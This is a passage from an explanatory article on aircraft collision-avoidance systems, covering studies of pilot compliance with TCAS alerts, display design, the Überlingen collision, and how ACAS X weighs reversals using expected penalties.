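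Lower compliance can therefore be an improvement when people have time to check the alerts. In the first experiment, the students typically took eight or nine seconds to respond to a conflict, longer than TCAS allows for a first response. There was also no second crew depending on what the student did. A designer of a collision warning system should be cautious about using this result to justify more false alerts.

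### Why pilots want to check

Pritchett and Hansman suggest that pilots check commands because they fear the system has failed, think it lacks information they have, or trust their own judgement more. Checking takes time, so it can cause harm even when the pilot ends up agreeing with the command. The share of commands that pilots reject therefore understates how often they stop to decide.

In an earlier simulator study by the same researchers, pilots landing on closely spaced parallel runways deviated from the advice of a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and they lost safe separation more often when they did. They seemed to judge the danger by a simpler rule than the system's, such as whether the other aircraft had entered a forbidden zone between the two runways.

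Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether people would agree with alerts more readily if the display showed the rule behind them. Twelve people watched a traffic display during simulated approaches and indicated when they thought the aircraft on the parallel path was turning towards them. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience and three had none. The display showed either the forbidden zone or a more sophisticated rule developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), or it showed neither. The alerts followed one of these two rules or were absent. Each person completed 36 runs.

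Without alerts, people reacted closer to the time set by whichever rule the display showed. When alerts followed the forbidden-zone rule, people reacted significantly closer to the time of the alert if the display showed either rule than if it showed neither. When alerts followed the MIT rule, people reacted fastest if the display showed that rule, but reaction times varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

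The researchers conclude that displays should match the logic of the alerts, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Showing the MIT rule also made people agree more with the forbidden-zone alerts, even though the two did not match, so perhaps any extra guidance on the display helped. The effect was uncertain for the better rule, which is the one pilots most need to accept. None of the participants were airline pilots, and the instructions told them to use their own judgement and did not require them to follow the alerts.

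At Überlingen, the copilot twice told his colleagues that TCAS was commanding a climb, but nobody mentioned that the Boeing was probably receiving the opposite command. A display that read "climb: other aircraft told to descend" would have made the conflict with the controller's instruction much clearer. It would also take longer to read, so researchers would have to test whether the benefit outweighed the delay. Pilots could learn in training that the other aircraft probably receives the opposite command, which would take no time in the air.

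### How ACAS X weighs a reversal

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, handles reversals differently. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere developed it to replace many of TCAS's hand-written rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every available command. A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert carries a smaller one. The system selects the command with the lowest expected penalty.

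Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 5 to a reversal, because a reversal might cause confusion and loss of trust. If continuing with the present command carries a 2% chance of collision and reversing carries a 0.5% chance, continuing has an expected penalty of 20. Reversing has an expected penalty of 10, made up of 5 for the reversal and 5 for the remaining collision risk, so the system reverses. If continuing carries only a 0.8% chance of collision, its expected penalty is 8 and the system keeps the command, because the small improvement in safety does not justify another reversal.

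ACAS X also treats the pilot's response as uncertain. Its calculations allow for pilots who react at different speeds, whereas TCAS projects a single standard response. In the example, suppose that reversing carries a 0.5% risk if the pilot reacts in time but a 10% risk if not, and that the pilot has an 80% chance of reacting in time. The average risk is then

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%.

The expected cost of reversing rises to 29, compared with 20 for continuing, so the system now keeps its original command. Reversing can be the worse choice in practice even when it would be best if pilots were perfect.

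This makes the system more robust to slow pilots, but the result depends on how well the assumed response times match real behaviour. If a crew have decided to obey a controller instead, more time may not make them any more likely to comply with the system. By the end, the Tupolev's crew had received two commands to climb, and only the copilot argued for following them.
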